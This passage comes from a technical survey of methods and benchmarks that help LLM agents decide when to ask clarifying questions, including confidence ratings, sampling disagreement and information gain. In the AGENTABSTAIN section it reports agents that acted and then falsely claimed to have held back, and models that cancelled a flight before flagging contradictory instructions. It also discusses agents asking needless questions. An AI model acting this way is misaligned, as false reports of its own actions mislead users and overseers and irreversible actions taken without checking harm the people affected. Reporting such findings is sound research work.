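A u of 0 means that the request has exactly one correct interpretation. At 0.5, the request leaves open at least one choice that the user probably has a preference about. At 1, critical details are missing. If u is at least 0.5, the agent must ask for clarification instead of acting. A low c never triggers a question. Both ratings stay in the agent's history, so it can use them later.

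Matsnev compared this with two methods that use only a confidence rating. One discards the rating after each step, and the other, called Uncertainty-Aware Memory, keeps it in the history. The prompts for both methods told agents to ask if the goal was ambiguous, but agents did not have to ask at any particular rating.

The tests used simulated online shopping and household chores, with half of the tasks deliberately underspecified. Underspecified shopping requests omitted details such as color or material, and household ones omitted either the object or its destination, as in "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about one of these tasks, it received the full request and continued. Five models attempted 100 tasks per method in each setting. The table gives the average F1 across models, with the score for always asking added for comparison.

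| Method | Shopping | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence only, discarded | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| Confidence only, kept in history | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| Separate ratings | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| Always asking | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Agents with separate ratings did clearly better than those with a single rating. Measured by F1, on shopping tasks they did worse than always asking, and on household tasks they did about the same. They were more accurate on household tasks, making the right decision on 68% of them, compared with 50% for always asking. GPT-5.1 found only 48% of the underspecified household tasks, but 94% of the tasks it flagged were underspecified.

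On shopping tasks, average accuracy was 49%, no better than chance. Only about a quarter of the tasks that GPT-OSS-120B flagged were underspecified. The model may have rated requests as more uncertain when they listed many required features, because matching products are hard to find. The method is supposed to prevent the model from mistaking a hard task for an unclear request.

It's also unclear how much of the improvement comes from having two ratings. The new method's prompt included advice to be meticulous and to consider whether a real user would accept any valid option. The other prompts lacked this advice, and Matsnev didn't test it on its own.

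The best threshold depended on the model. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.75 lifted DeepSeek-v3.2's F1 on household tasks from 0.72 to 0.88, but cut GPT-5.1's from 0.64 to 0.07. A developer would therefore have to set the threshold separately for each model, using requests already known to be clear or unclear.

The extra ratings may also distract the agent. Matsnev found that agents sometimes reasoned at length about whether the goal was complete and only briefly about what to do. Across all models and five sets of tasks, average success was 28.6% when agents gave a confidence rating that was then discarded and 27.0% when they gave separate ratings. That difference could be chance, since each task was run only once, but DeepSeek's drop from 54% to 23% on household tasks is harder to explain that way.

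### Checklists and longer conversations

An agent can use a checklist to decide when to start and stop asking questions. For a trip, the list might contain a destination, dates and a budget. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) marks each item as unfilled, filled or in conflict (for example, when the user has named two different budgets). The agent should ask until every required item is filled and none is in conflict.

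Luo and colleagues' benchmark has 6,120 conversations, built from 1,020 ambiguous requests and six kinds of simulated user. The model should answer if the user replies precisely or refuses to clarify, and ask again if the reply is vague, off-topic, contradictory or factually wrong. They record only whether the model should ask or answer at each turn, because listing the required details for every open-ended request would take too much work.

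Every opening request was ambiguous, and ten models responded to an average of 77% of them with a question. Llama 3.1 8B asked least often, at 53%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash most often, at 89%. At the second turn, the models asked another question after 78% of the unhelpful replies, but also after 34% of the precise replies and 56% of the refusals.

Luo and colleagues conclude that models consistently ask too little. Their results fit this only at the first turn, where asking too much was impossible. At the second turn, models asked needless questions at a higher rate than they failed to ask needed ones, relative to the opportunities for each. But models differed greatly. Qwen 2.5 7B asked about 87% of the time on opening requests, but then answered after most vague replies, as if one question were enough regardless of the reply.

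The paper also reports that average accuracy falls sharply as a conversation goes on, from 77% at the first turn to 54% at the second and 49% at the third. Most of the first drop seems to come from how these figures were calculated. For nearly every model, the second-turn figure is close to the model's first-turn accuracy multiplied by the second-turn accuracy given elsewhere in the paper. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, 89.4% × 72.4% is 64.7%, and the reported figure is 64.4%. The figures therefore appear to count a conversation as correct only if the model has made every decision correctly so far, so they would fall even if the model were just as good at later turns. Second-turn accuracy on its own averaged 71%. The benchmark is thus weak evidence that under-asking increases as conversations get longer.

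Luo and colleagues also built an agent, ClarifyAgent, that fills in a checklist, guesses the type of user and then decides whether to ask. It raised second-turn accuracy from 71% to 88% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 58% to 88% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Guessing the user's type gives the agent an advantage, because it chooses from the same six types that determine the correct decision in the benchmark. But Qwen still reached 82% without guessing, so most of its gain came from the rest of the process. The agent needs five model calls per turn, and with Llama it still asked needlessly after 42% of precise replies.

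### Paired tasks

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures misses and false alarms together, using 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. The agent should carry out one task in each pair and hold back on the other, because a single change has, for example, removed a necessary detail or made the instructions contradictory. Holding back can mean asking a question or refusing. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it handles both tasks correctly, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero, and one that chooses at random scores at most 25% on average.

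The 17 models tested correctly handled 80.6% of the tasks they should carry out and 59.1% of those they should not. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best paired score, 59.5%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had 59.4%. Gemini carried out more of the tasks it should (90.5%, against 76.5% for Opus), but Opus held back on more of the tasks it should not carry out (79.0%, against 65.4% for Gemini). Opus would therefore have scored far higher than Gemini on a test made up only of tasks to hold back on.

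The models had higher average paired scores on missing details (51%) than on ambiguous instructions (39%). Similarly, agents in *AM-Bench* asked more often about missing goals and context than about ambiguous ones. A failure on a task the agent should carry out may be a false alarm, but the agent may also have tried the task and failed.

In 17.8% of runs on tasks where they should have held back, agents took no forbidden action but also didn't refuse or ask a question, which leaves the user without an explanation. In another 2.6%, they acted and then claimed to have held back. Seven models canceled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. Some problems became apparent only while the agent was working, and in 74% of the failures on those tasks, a tool had already returned the evidence. As in Su and Cardie's tests, models often didn't stop even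 when they had the relevant information.

### Reading ambiguity from a model's internal activity

If a model registers ambiguity without mentioning it, a developer could try to detect this with a probe, a small classifier that uses the numbers the model computes as it processes a request. In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) trained probes on three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The probes separated ambiguous from clear questions with 91% to 97% accuracy. This is far better than the near-chance results Chen and colleagues got by asking small models directly, though the two studies used different models and questions. Much of the signal came from one to three neurons.

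The probes may have learned to detect length or detail rather than ambiguity. Each clear question was a more detailed rewrite of an ambiguous one, such as "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" with "NBA" added. The signal also appeared in the model's first few layers, which would fit a simple feature of the wording. The probes labeled about 89% to 98% of 1,000 separate trivia questions as clear, but this doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, because trivia questions tend to be detailed too. A useful check would be to compare the probes with a classifier that uses only the number of words in the prompt, as *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) does for probes that predict a model's success.

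A probe also shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it, as *What do your logits know?* (2026) points out. Zhang and colleagues tested whether models use it by changing the activity of the neurons they had found. They tried this on ambiguous questions from one dataset that the models had always answered directly. After the change, the models declined to answer or asked for clarification in 13% to 52% of cases. The neurons therefore affect behavior. But the change may simply make a model more reluctant to answer, because the researchers derived it by comparing ambiguous questions the model had declined or queried with clear ones it had answered.

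## Finding ambiguity by sampling different interpretations

Instead of asking a model whether a request is unclear, a developer can have the model carry it out several times and compare the results. If the request is clear, the results should amount to the same thing. If they differ, the model may have read the request in different ways. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model produces several samples from the same request, which can be interpretations, answers or programs. Models choose their words partly at random, so the samples can differ. A setting called the temperature controls how much.
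2. A program or another model groups the samples that amount to the same thing.
3. Each group's share of the samples serves as its probability, and the entropy of these shares measures the disagreement.

Suppose a user asks for a function that will "remove duplicates from the list", and a model writes five programs:

| Program | How it works | Output for 1, 2, 2, 3 | Output for 3, 1, 3, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
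| A | Copies each number the first time it appears | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| B | Turns the numbers into dictionary keys, which can't repeat | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| C | Deletes each number that appears earlier in the list | 1, 2, 3 | 3, 1, 2 |
| D | Turns the list into a set and sorts it | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| E | Sorts the list and skips any number equal to the one before | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

The first input doesn't reveal the difference because its numbers are already in ascending order. On the second input, A, B and C keep the original order, while D and E return a sorted list. This three-two split has an entropy of 0.97 bits. The difference also suggests what to ask: "Should I keep the original order or sort the result?"

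### Comparing what programs do

*ClarifyGPT* (Mu, Shi and colleagues, 2023) automated this comparison for GPT-4 and an early ChatGPT model, so its results are dated. The model first wrote some test inputs, including difficult ones. Software then made many more through small changes, such as adding 1 to a number or repeating an item in a list. Next, the model wrote several programs, and ClarifyGPT ran them all on these inputs. If the outputs always matched, it returned one of the programs without asking anything. Otherwise, it grouped the programs by output, took one from each group, and had the model identify the differences between them and write questions about those differences.

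ClarifyGPT flagged 140 of 427 short Python problems and asked an average of 2.85 questions about each. Ten people answered them, and the share of problems GPT-4 solved rose from 71.0% to 80.8%. With simulated answers it reached 78.7%, compared with 73.8% for a tool that asked about every problem. The ten people could see the tests' expected outputs, so they may have given hints that a real user wouldn't. Mu and colleagues measured only whether the final programs worked, so it's unclear how many of the 140 problems were really ambiguous.

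Newer evidence on that point is discouraging. In *CONTRA*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) retested ClarifyGPT with GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 419 programming tasks with known gaps and 80 complete ones. They counted a question as correct if it covered a gap no earlier question had covered. On average, 16.6% of ClarifyGPT's questions were correct, and it covered 28.3% of the gaps. A plain prompt that let the model choose between asking and writing code covered fewer gaps (19.3%), but 41.6% of its questions were correct, and its F1 was higher (0.25 compared with 0.20). ClarifyGPT's results also depended heavily on the model. It covered more than twice as many gaps as the plain prompt with GPT-5-mini, but little more than half as many with Gemini 3.1 Pro.

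The groups can also supply the answer options. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) sorts candidate programs into groups by behavior and turns the groups into a small set of multiple-choice answers, so the user can choose a behavior without reading code.

### Simulating the user's reply

Answers to a factual question can differ because the question is unclear or because the model doesn't know the answer. INTENT-SIM, the 2023 method of Zhang and Choi, tries to separate the two by sampling what the user might have meant:

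1. The model writes one clarifying question.
2. It plays the user and replies to that question ten times.
3. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, groups the replies.
4. The entropy of the groups measures how unclear the request is.

For "How many Grammy Awards does Whitney Houston have?", the model generated a clarifying question about whether the user meant awards won or nominations. The user meant awards won in 80% of the simulated replies and nominations in 20%, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits. If the user had meant awards won in every reply, the entropy would have been zero, and the agent could have answered without asking.

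Zhang and Choi tested whether this entropy could identify when clarification would improve the result. INTENT-SIM had the highest AUROC of four methods in four of six combinations of model and task, but its scores ranged only from 0.50 (chance) to 0.63. On factual questions with GPT-3, INTENT-SIM's simulation of the user barely improved on simply comparing the model's answers (0.628 versus 0.625).

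It sometimes did better at choosing a few inputs to ask about. When LLaMA-2 7B Chat had to judge whether one sentence followed from another, clarifying the 10% of inputs with the highest entropy brought 24% of the gain from clarifying them all, compared with about 10% for a random choice. But on factual questions, the same model got only 6% of the gain this way. Ten samples are also too few to rank inputs finely, because many end up with the same entropy.

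The method can find an ambiguity only if the model asks about it. If the model had asked about a time period instead, the replies would not have revealed the choice between awards and nominations.

Grouping can hide an ambiguity too. INTENT-SIM links two replies if either follows from the other, and puts all replies connected by links into one group. For the sentence "There, on the trunk", some simulated replies meant the back of a car and others a storage chest. A vague reply such as "something for storing things" could follow from both, which would merge the two groups and reduce the entropy to zero.

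### Comparing answers from several models

*CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) pools answers from different models instead of sampling one model repeatedly. The process labels queries automatically to provide training data for a smaller model. Five models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, each answer the query once. Another model converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and CLAIM groups answers whose numbers are similar. If the entropy across the groups is above a threshold, CLAIM marks the query as needing clarification.

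CLAIM's entropy threshold is 0.45 in the paper's units, or about 0.65 bits. Even when only one of the five models disagrees, the entropy is 0.72 bits, so CLAIM flags a query whenever the answers are not unanimous.

Yang and colleagues combine this signal with the output of a separate model that checks whether the query lacks essential information. If the two signals conflict, another model decides. The signals conflicted on 52% of the training queries, close to the 50% expected if each were a coin toss, and on 28% to 47% of the queries in three test sets. The deciding model therefore has a large influence on the labels.

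The table shows the share of queries that needed clarification, the share flagged because repeated samples from one model disagreed, and the share flagged because the five models disagreed with each other. The last column gives the accuracy of the whole process, including the two extra judgments.

| Test set | Needed clarification | Flagged, one model | Flagged, five models | Accuracy of whole process |
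|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClariLM-test (synthetic queries) | 61.9% | 53.9% | 77.8% | 72.0% |
| IN3 (vague task instructions) | 88.0% | 34.3% | 73.2% | 85.2% |
| CLAMBER (general questions) | 50.0% | 31.0% | 61.1% | 59.6% |

The first column of figures shows the accuracy of an agent that always asks. CLAIM's process is about 10 percentage points more accurate than that on two sets and slightly less accurate on IN3. Five models disagreed with one another much more often than repeated samples from one model did. Yang and colleagues suggest that a single model tends to keep giving the same reading, even at a higher temperature.

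However, more disagreement doesn't mean better detection. On two of the sets, the five models flagged more queries than needed clarification. On CLAMBER, a model that Yang and colleagues trained on labels from disagreement alone was right 48.6% of the time, no better than chance, while one trained on labels from the whole process was right 62.0% of the time.

### When all the samples share a wrong reading

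"Remove duplicates" has a third reading that none of the five programs follows. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of ambiguous programming requests called Orchid, notes that the phrase can mean removing every number that occurs more than once. The list 3, 1, 3, 2 would then become 1, 2. A user who wants this gets a question about sorting, and neither of the answers it offers is right.

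If all five programs had kept the original order, the agent would not have asked a question. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (Richter and Papadakis, 2026) found that programs often agree like this even when the request is unclear. In one example, the task was to find the maximum value in a list of whole numbers, decimals and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the tests required the largest whole number.

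Richter and Papadakis took ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory rewrites of short Python problems from earlier work, and had three models each write ten programs per rewrite. Depending on the model and the type of change, all ten programs behaved the same for 50% to 73% of the rewritten problems. For 23% to 55%, all ten behaved the same and were wrong, compared with only 10% to 11% for the original problems. On competition problems, unclear wording made almost no difference to how often all ten were wrong in the same way, perhaps because those descriptions include examples of inputs and outputs.

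Sampling also can't reveal an interpretation that depends on facts the model hasn't learned. If a model has learned about only one film of *The Jungle Book*, it will give the same voice actor for the snake in every sample.

Taking more samples or raising the temperature helps somewhat. With GPT-4.1-mini, going from 10 to 25 samples cut the share of original Python problems with uniformly wrong programs from 11.1% to 8.5%, at 2.5 times the cost. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 cut it from 15.1% to 10.3% at no extra cost. Richter and Papadakis calculate that it takes about 300 samples to be 95% confident that the next one has less than a 1% chance of behaving differently from the rest. For 378 problems, that would cost about $391 with Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared with $13 for ten samples each. The guarantee covers only interpretations the model would produce, not everything the user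 might mean.

When samples differ, they may not differ on the point that matters. If two wrong programs disagree only about how to handle an empty list, the agent will ask about empty lists. Richter and Papadakis simulated conversations in the style of ClarifyGPT, in which GPT-4.1-mini kept asking questions until all its programs agreed. The share of ambiguous problems it solved rose from 36% to 51%, still well below the 76% it solved with the original wording.

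The share of problems with uniformly wrong programs also rose during these conversations, from 23% to 49%. The conversations stopped only when the programs agreed, so every problem ended as either solved or uniformly wrong. The increase therefore doesn't show that the questions did harm.

### Disagreement without ambiguity

Samples can also differ when the request is clear. "Name a prime number between 10 and 20" has four correct answers, and the user presumably doesn't mind which one they get. Other differences come from mistakes. Suppose a sixth program for removing duplicates skips a number only if it equals the one before it, but doesn't sort the list first. It returns 3, 1, 3, 2 unchanged and forms a new group, even though the error has nothing to do with the wording of the request.

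*Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) also runs several programs and groups them by output, but if no group is large enough, it treats the code as unreliable and returns nothing. Given the same programs, ClarifyGPT would ask the user a question.

*Clarity Is Not Assumed* gives an idea of how much disagreement is due to ambiguity. It had older models write five programs for each request in Orchid and counted the pairs that produced different test results. On simple tasks, 14% of GPT-4's pairs conflicted when the request was clear and 28% when it was ambiguous. On harder tasks, the figures were 23% and 31%. For CodeLlama, the weakest model, they were 50% and 48%. Disagreement is a weaker sign of ambiguity when the model struggles with the task.

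Pooling models can make this worse. Across five models on the harder tasks, 51% of pairs conflicted on clear requests and 57% on ambiguous ones. CodeLlama was one of the five, so a pool of strong models would probably do better. Still, some of the extra disagreement CLAIM gets from using several models may have the same cause.

A real difference in behavior may still not matter to the user. Program A can handle a list whose items are lists, but program B stops with an error because Python doesn't accept a list as a dictionary key. Asking about this wouldn't help a user who only has a list of numbers.

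Running code is also possible only for some tasks. Mu and colleagues note that their method doesn't suit programs that take images or files as input, or that return no value. An agent that sends emails or changes a database can't carry out five versions of a task to see how they differ, so it would have to compare plans or drafts.

### Looking for other readings directly

One remedy is to tell the model to produce samples that differ from each other. Kobalczyk, Astorga and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs*, using a guessing game in which GPT-3.5 Turbo listed animals that fitted the clues so far. The researchers measured the diversity of each list by how evenly 330 yes-or-no questions divided it. When the prompt asked for a diverse and representative list, 10 animals scored 0.57, almost as much as 30 animals without that instruction (0.58). The researchers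 then use such samples to score possible questions. Animals are an easy case, though, because a model can name hundreds of them, while it may have trouble producing other interpretations of a request.

A deliberately varied list is also a poor guide to which readings are likely, because the instruction to vary the readings favors unusual ones. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues weight each proposed intent by how well it fits the conversation, which avoids this problem.

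Another remedy is to look for the open points before writing programs. In *Pinning Decisions Before Failure*, Mitsui (2026) has a model list what a request leaves open. For each point, the model writes two short programs that differ only on that point and proposes an input to test them. Mitsui keeps the input only if the programs give different outputs. For example, a request for a function that computes the volume of a sphere may leave open what to do with a negative radius. A radius of −2 separates the two programs because one reports an error and the other returns −33.51, while a radius of 3.5 gives the same volume in both.

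Mitsui tested this on 40 small tasks, each with one planted gap and two reference programs that resolved it differently. Using the method, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each found an input that made the reference programs give different outputs in 37 tasks. When the models skipped writing and running two programs, one found such an input in 31 tasks and the other in 36. Strong models can therefore often find a gap when told to look for one, even if their ordinary samples would all agree.

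The drawback is that they also find many other things. Mitsui had a model review ten of the requests for possible gaps, three times each. It named the planted gap every time, but it listed a median of seven points per review, and only 17% of the points overall concerned the planted gap.

Fang and colleagues designed CONTRA to filter such a list. It first drops questions that are irrelevant or that the request already answers. For each remaining question, it takes two plausible answers, writes three programs for each answer, and runs all six on the same inputs. An output counts only if at least two of an answer's three programs produce it, which reduces the effect of isolated coding errors. CONTRA keeps the question if the two answers lead to different outputs on at least one input, and drops it later if the user's other replies have settled it.

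Across the four models, 45% of CONTRA's questions were correct, and its questions covered 38% of the gaps. For ClarifyGPT, the figures were 17% and 28%. Running the programs explains only part of the difference. When Fang and colleagues left out that step with GPT-5-mini, the share of correct questions fell from 36% to 28%, but the questions covered slightly more of the gaps (39%, up from 35%).

Using six programs for every candidate question takes a lot of compute. A lighter version of CONTRA picks the next question to ask and checks only that one, which cut the number of checks by 66% to 96%. F1 barely changed for three of the models but fell from 0.50 to 0.36 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

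## Choosing the question that narrows the interpretations most

An agent with several interpretations of a request can usually think of several questions to ask. For "Add last quarter's sales to the report", it could ask "Calendar or fiscal quarter?" or "Gross or net?" A common way to choose is to ask the question with the highest expected information gain, which is the average amount that the answer would reduce the entropy of the agent's belief. This measure comes from the theory of experimental design, which helps scientists choose the experiment they will learn most from. *Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* (2026) credits it to a 1956 paper by the statistician Dennis Lindley.

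### Calculating the gain

The agent doesn't know the answer in advance, so it considers every possible one. For each answer, it updates its belief as if the user had given it and calculates the entropy left. It then averages these entropies, weighted by how likely each answer is, and subtracts the average from the current entropy:

expected gain = H(now) − [P(answer 1) × H(after answer 1) + P(answer 2) × H(after answer 2) + …]

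In the sales example, the probabilities were 0.4 for calendar gross, 0.2 for calendar net, 0.3 for fiscal gross and 0.1 for fiscal net, which gives an entropy of 1.846 bits.

| Question | Answers and their probabilities | Entropy left by each | Average entropy left | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar or fiscal quarter? | Calendar 0.6, fiscal 0.4 | 0.918, 0.811 | 0.875 | 0.971 |
| Gross or net? | Gross 0.7, net 0.3 | 0.985, 0.918 | 0.965 | 0.881 |

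By this measure, the agent should ask about the quarter first.

The average matters because a single answer can increase the agent's uncertainty. Suppose an agent gives one interpretation a probability of 0.9 and two others 0.05 each, so the entropy is 0.57 bits. If it asks whether the user means the likely one and the user says no, two equally likely interpretations remain, and the entropy rises to 1 bit. The question still reduces entropy by 0.47 bits on average, because the probability of a "no" is only 0.1.

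Yang and colleagues skip the average when they choose questions for CLAIM's training data. They simulate one answer to each candidate question and keep the question with the largest fall in entropy. In the sales example, the simulated answers might be "calendar" and "net". Both leave 0.918 bits, so the two questions would look equally good. (Deng and colleagues also use information gain in training, as a reward for the model that asks.)

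### Why an even split is best

Both gains in the table equal the entropy of the answer. An answer that is "calendar" with probability 0.6 and "fiscal" with probability 0.4 has an entropy of 0.971 bits, which equals the question's gain. The two are equal whenever each interpretation determines the answer, for example when a user who means the calendar quarter always says "calendar".

To see why, take an interpretation with probability p that leads to answer a. If the user gives that answer, the agent rescales p to p / P(a), so −log₂ p in the entropy formula becomes −log₂ p + log₂ P(a). Averaging over all interpretations gives:

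average entropy left = Σ p × (−log₂ p) + Σ p × log₂ P(a)

The sum on the left is the current entropy, H(now). In the sum on the right, the probabilities of the interpretations that share an answer add up to P(a), so the whole sum equals the sum of P(a) × log₂ P(a) over the answers. This is −H(answer), where H(answer) is the entropy of the answer. The average remaining entropy is therefore H(now) − H(answer), and the gain is H(answer).

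If all interpretations are equally likely, the best yes-or-no question splits them in half. With eight interpretations, a question that separates one from the other seven yields an average of 0.54 bits of information, one that separates two from six yields 0.81, and one that separates four from four yields 1 bit, the most a yes-or-no question can yield. An agent that halves the possibilities each time needs three questions to identify one of eight interpretations and 20 to identify one of about a million.

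A question with more possible answers can gain more information. If it divides the interpretations into n equal groups, each answer has a probability of 1/n and the gain is log₂ n bits. Kobalczyk and colleagues derive the same result about equal groups, but they print the maximum gain as proportional to log(|H|/n), where |H| is the number of possible solutions. That expression gives the entropy that remains after the answer. If a question divides eight solutions into four equal groups, it gains 2 bits and 1 bit remains.

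### Active Task Disambiguation

Kobalczyk and colleagues turned this principle into a method called Active Task Disambiguation. At each turn, the agent:

1. samples several solutions that fit everything the user has said so far;
2. writes several candidate questions;
3. works out which answer each solution implies for each question;
4. groups the solutions by answer and calculates the entropy of the groups' shares;
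5. asks the question with the highest entropy;
6. adds the answer to the request as a new requirement and samples again.

Each solution represents one interpretation of the request. With the five programs for removing duplicates, asking what the function should return for 3, 1, 3, 2 gains 0.97 bits of information. Asking about 1, 2, 2, 3 gains nothing, because all five programs return the same result.

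The researchers first tested the method on a game of Twenty Questions shortened to ten turns. The model had to identify one of 15 animals, such as a pangolin or a rabbit, without seeing the list. At each turn it sampled 20 animals and five questions. It then ranked ten guesses, which earned 10 points if the right animal was ranked first and 0 if it was missing. The table shows the average score after ten questions.

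| How the model chose each question | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote one question and asked it | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.9 |
| Wrote five and picked one by its own judgment | 5.1 | 6.6 | 5.1 |
| Wrote five and asked the one with the highest gain | 6.2 | 6.8 | 6.3 |

Calculating the gain beat the model's own judgment each time, but only just with GPT-4o-mini.

In the coding experiments, the "questions" were test cases. The user either said whether a proposed result was correct or supplied the correct output for a given input. The experiments used 48 tasks from HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, and 47 harder ones from APPS, a set of competition problems. These exclude tasks that the models already solved almost every time. The table shows the percentage of programs that passed the hidden tests after four questions.

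| | HumanEval, GPT-3.5 Turbo | HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini | APPS, GPT-3.5 Turbo | APPS, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any question | 44–47 | 70–71 | 31–33 | 35–36 |
| User confirms or rejects, no selection | 70.8 | 79.6 | 62.4 | 62.9 |
| User confirms or rejects, highest gain | 85.6 | 81.5 | 71.3 | 75.3 |
| User supplies output, no selection | 75.9 | 83.5 | 69.7 | 75.1 |
| User supplies output, highest gain | 85.0 | 83.8 | 77.3 | 87.2 |

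GPT-4o-mini gained less than two points from selecting questions on HumanEval, but it gained 12 points on APPS, more than GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Kobalczyk and colleagues report that selecting questions helps more capable models less, which holds on HumanEval but not on APPS. GPT-4o-mini may have gained little on HumanEval because the problems are easier and left it little room to improve.

These tests favor the method because the answers came from running a reference program, so they were never vague or mistaken. Some of the improvement may also be unrelated to ambiguity. As the paper notes, examples of correct output can help a model write working code even when the description is clear.

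When the model has to work out the answers itself, the paper's formula gives about 125 model calls per turn for 20 solutions and five questions, compared with one call for just writing a question. For code, the agent can run the programs instead, which cuts this to about 25 calls. The method also doesn't decide whether a request is unclear or when to stop asking.

### Database queries

The interpretations can be individual points on which candidate solutions differ, rather than complete solutions. The system in *Interactive Text-to-SQL via Expected Information Gain for Disambiguation* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2025) translates questions into SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A model writes several SQL queries with a probability for each, and the system treats every difference between them as a decision the user could make. It asks about the decision with the highest expected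 information gain, discards the queries that conflict with the answer, and repeats until one query is probable enough or no differences remain.

Their example is "List employees who joined after 2020 in sales", with four candidate queries:

| Joined | Department | Columns to show | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| After January 1, 2020 | Sales | All | 0.4 |
| After January 1, 2020 | Sales | ID and name | 0.2 |
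| On or after January 1, 2021 | Sales | All | 0.2 |
| On or after January 1, 2021 | Sales or marketing | ID and name | 0.2 |

The entropy over the possible queries is 1.92 bits. A question about marketing separates the last query from the others and gains 0.72 bits. Questions about the date and the columns each gain 0.97 bits, but the date matters more because a wrong date puts the wrong people on the list, while the user can ignore extra columns. To tell these two questions apart, an agent has to score them by their effect on the result.

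Qiu and colleagues tested the system on 290 questions for which the model gave no query a probability of 0.7 or more. With simulated answers, the final query returned the right data 76.6% of the time. When the decision to ask about was picked at random, the figure was roughly 70%, so much of the benefit may come from asking anything relevant. On a harder benchmark, Spider 2.0, adding the method to four existing systems raised the accuracy of each by about three percentage points, and the best one went from 24.9% to 27.9%. That test compared asking with not asking, so it doesn't show that choosing by information gain helped.

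The paper also offers a faster calculation that covers only the decisions leading to the most probable query. This can miss the best question, contrary to the paper's claim that it always finds the best one. Suppose the most probable query has a probability of 0.3 and differs from three others at the first decision, while those three have probabilities of 0.23 each and differ from one another only at a later decision. By the paper's formula, asking about the first decision gains 0.88 bits of information and asking about the later one gains 1.11, but the faster calculation leaves out the later one.

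### Tool calls

When an agent acts by calling a tool, the tool's definition often lists the possible interpretations. A flight-booking tool might accept three cabin classes. Suri, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents*, use these lists to decide what to ask. Their example is a user who says "call Alex from work" and has two contacts named Alex. An agent that considers only the wording might ask which Alex, but if it checks the contacts, it finds that only one has a work number and doesn't need to ask.

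In SAGE-Agent, a model proposes tool calls and leaves blank any argument (a value the tool needs) that it can't fill. A filled argument counts as certain and scores 1, a blank one with k allowed values scores 1/k, and a blank one with unlimited allowed values scores 0.0001. The system multiplies these scores to get the probability of the call, then rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to 1. If there are three cabin classes, a booking that lacks only the class scores 1/3 before rescaling, and one that also lacks a choice between one-way and return scores 1/6.

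SAGE-Agent scores a question by how much it should raise the probability of the leading candidate, rather than by how much it should reduce entropy. In the sales example, the agent's best guess is right with probability 0.4. If it knew the quarter, it would choose gross sales either way and be right with probability 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. If it knew only whether to use gross or net, it would choose the calendar quarter and be right with probability 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The question about the quarter again scores higher, with a gain of 0.3 compared with 0.2. The system then subtracts a penalty for each time it has already asked about the same argument, and stops asking when the best score is too low.

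To test this, the researchers built ClarifyBench, which covers documents, vehicle controls, stock trading, travel and files. It has 241 complete requests, 213 ambiguous ones and 198 that would fail if the agent followed them literally. A simulated user answers only the question the agent asks. The table shows GPT-4o's results on the ambiguous requests.

| Method | Tool calls with correct arguments | Questions per task |
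|---|---|---|
| Plain agent with a tool for asking | 42.9% | 2.68 |
| Active Task Disambiguation | 45.6% | 3.42 |
| Plain agent with tool definitions in its prompt | 55.7% | 2.56 |
| SAGE-Agent | 59.7% | 1.39 |

Giving the plain agent the tool definitions brought most of the improvement in accuracy. The scoring added four points, which is small given how widely results varied between tasks, but it also cut the number of questions by almost half. Active Task Disambiguation did poorly here, but Suri and colleagues tested a version they had adapted to use fewer tokens, and the method has no rule for when to stop asking. SAGE-Agent still asked too many questions, averaging 1.08 per task on complete requests, which should have needed no clarification.

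In theory, the penalty for repeated questions shouldn't be necessary, because asking again about something the user has clearly answered would add no information. In practice, the penalty cut the number of questions by 18% to 27% and barely changed accuracy. This suggests that answers often left the point unclear or that the system failed to record them.

The approach also treats a filled argument as certain, even if the model guessed its value. Suri and colleagues say their approach separates what the user left open from what the model is unsure about, but it does so only if the model leaves the right arguments blank.

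### Searching a database of books

*CLARINET* (Chi, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that choosing questions by expected information gain works only as well as the estimates used to calculate it. The study used requests from people trying to identify a half-remembered book, and a database of 1,877 documents. The researchers trained a small model to write questions whose answers would move the right book up the ranking. After nine questions to a simulated user, the right book ranked first in 58.5% of searches with the trained model, 48.9% with questions chosen by expected information gain, and 42.2% with randomly chosen questions.

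When a few books had most of the probability, choosing by information gain kept producing similar questions to separate them. If the right book wasn't among them, those questions were wasted. The calculation also relied on a small model, Flan-T5-base, to predict the answer for every book. The result is therefore mainly evidence of how information gain performs when the probabilities and predicted answers are poor, and weaker evidence about the principle itself.

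### Answers that are uncertain or wrong

The entropy of the answer equals the gain only if each interpretation fixes the answer. Otherwise, part of the uncertainty about the answer has nothing to do with what the agent wants to know, and the agent has to subtract that part:

expected gain = H(answer) − [p₁ × H(answer under interpretation 1) + p₂ × H(answer under interpretation 2) + …]

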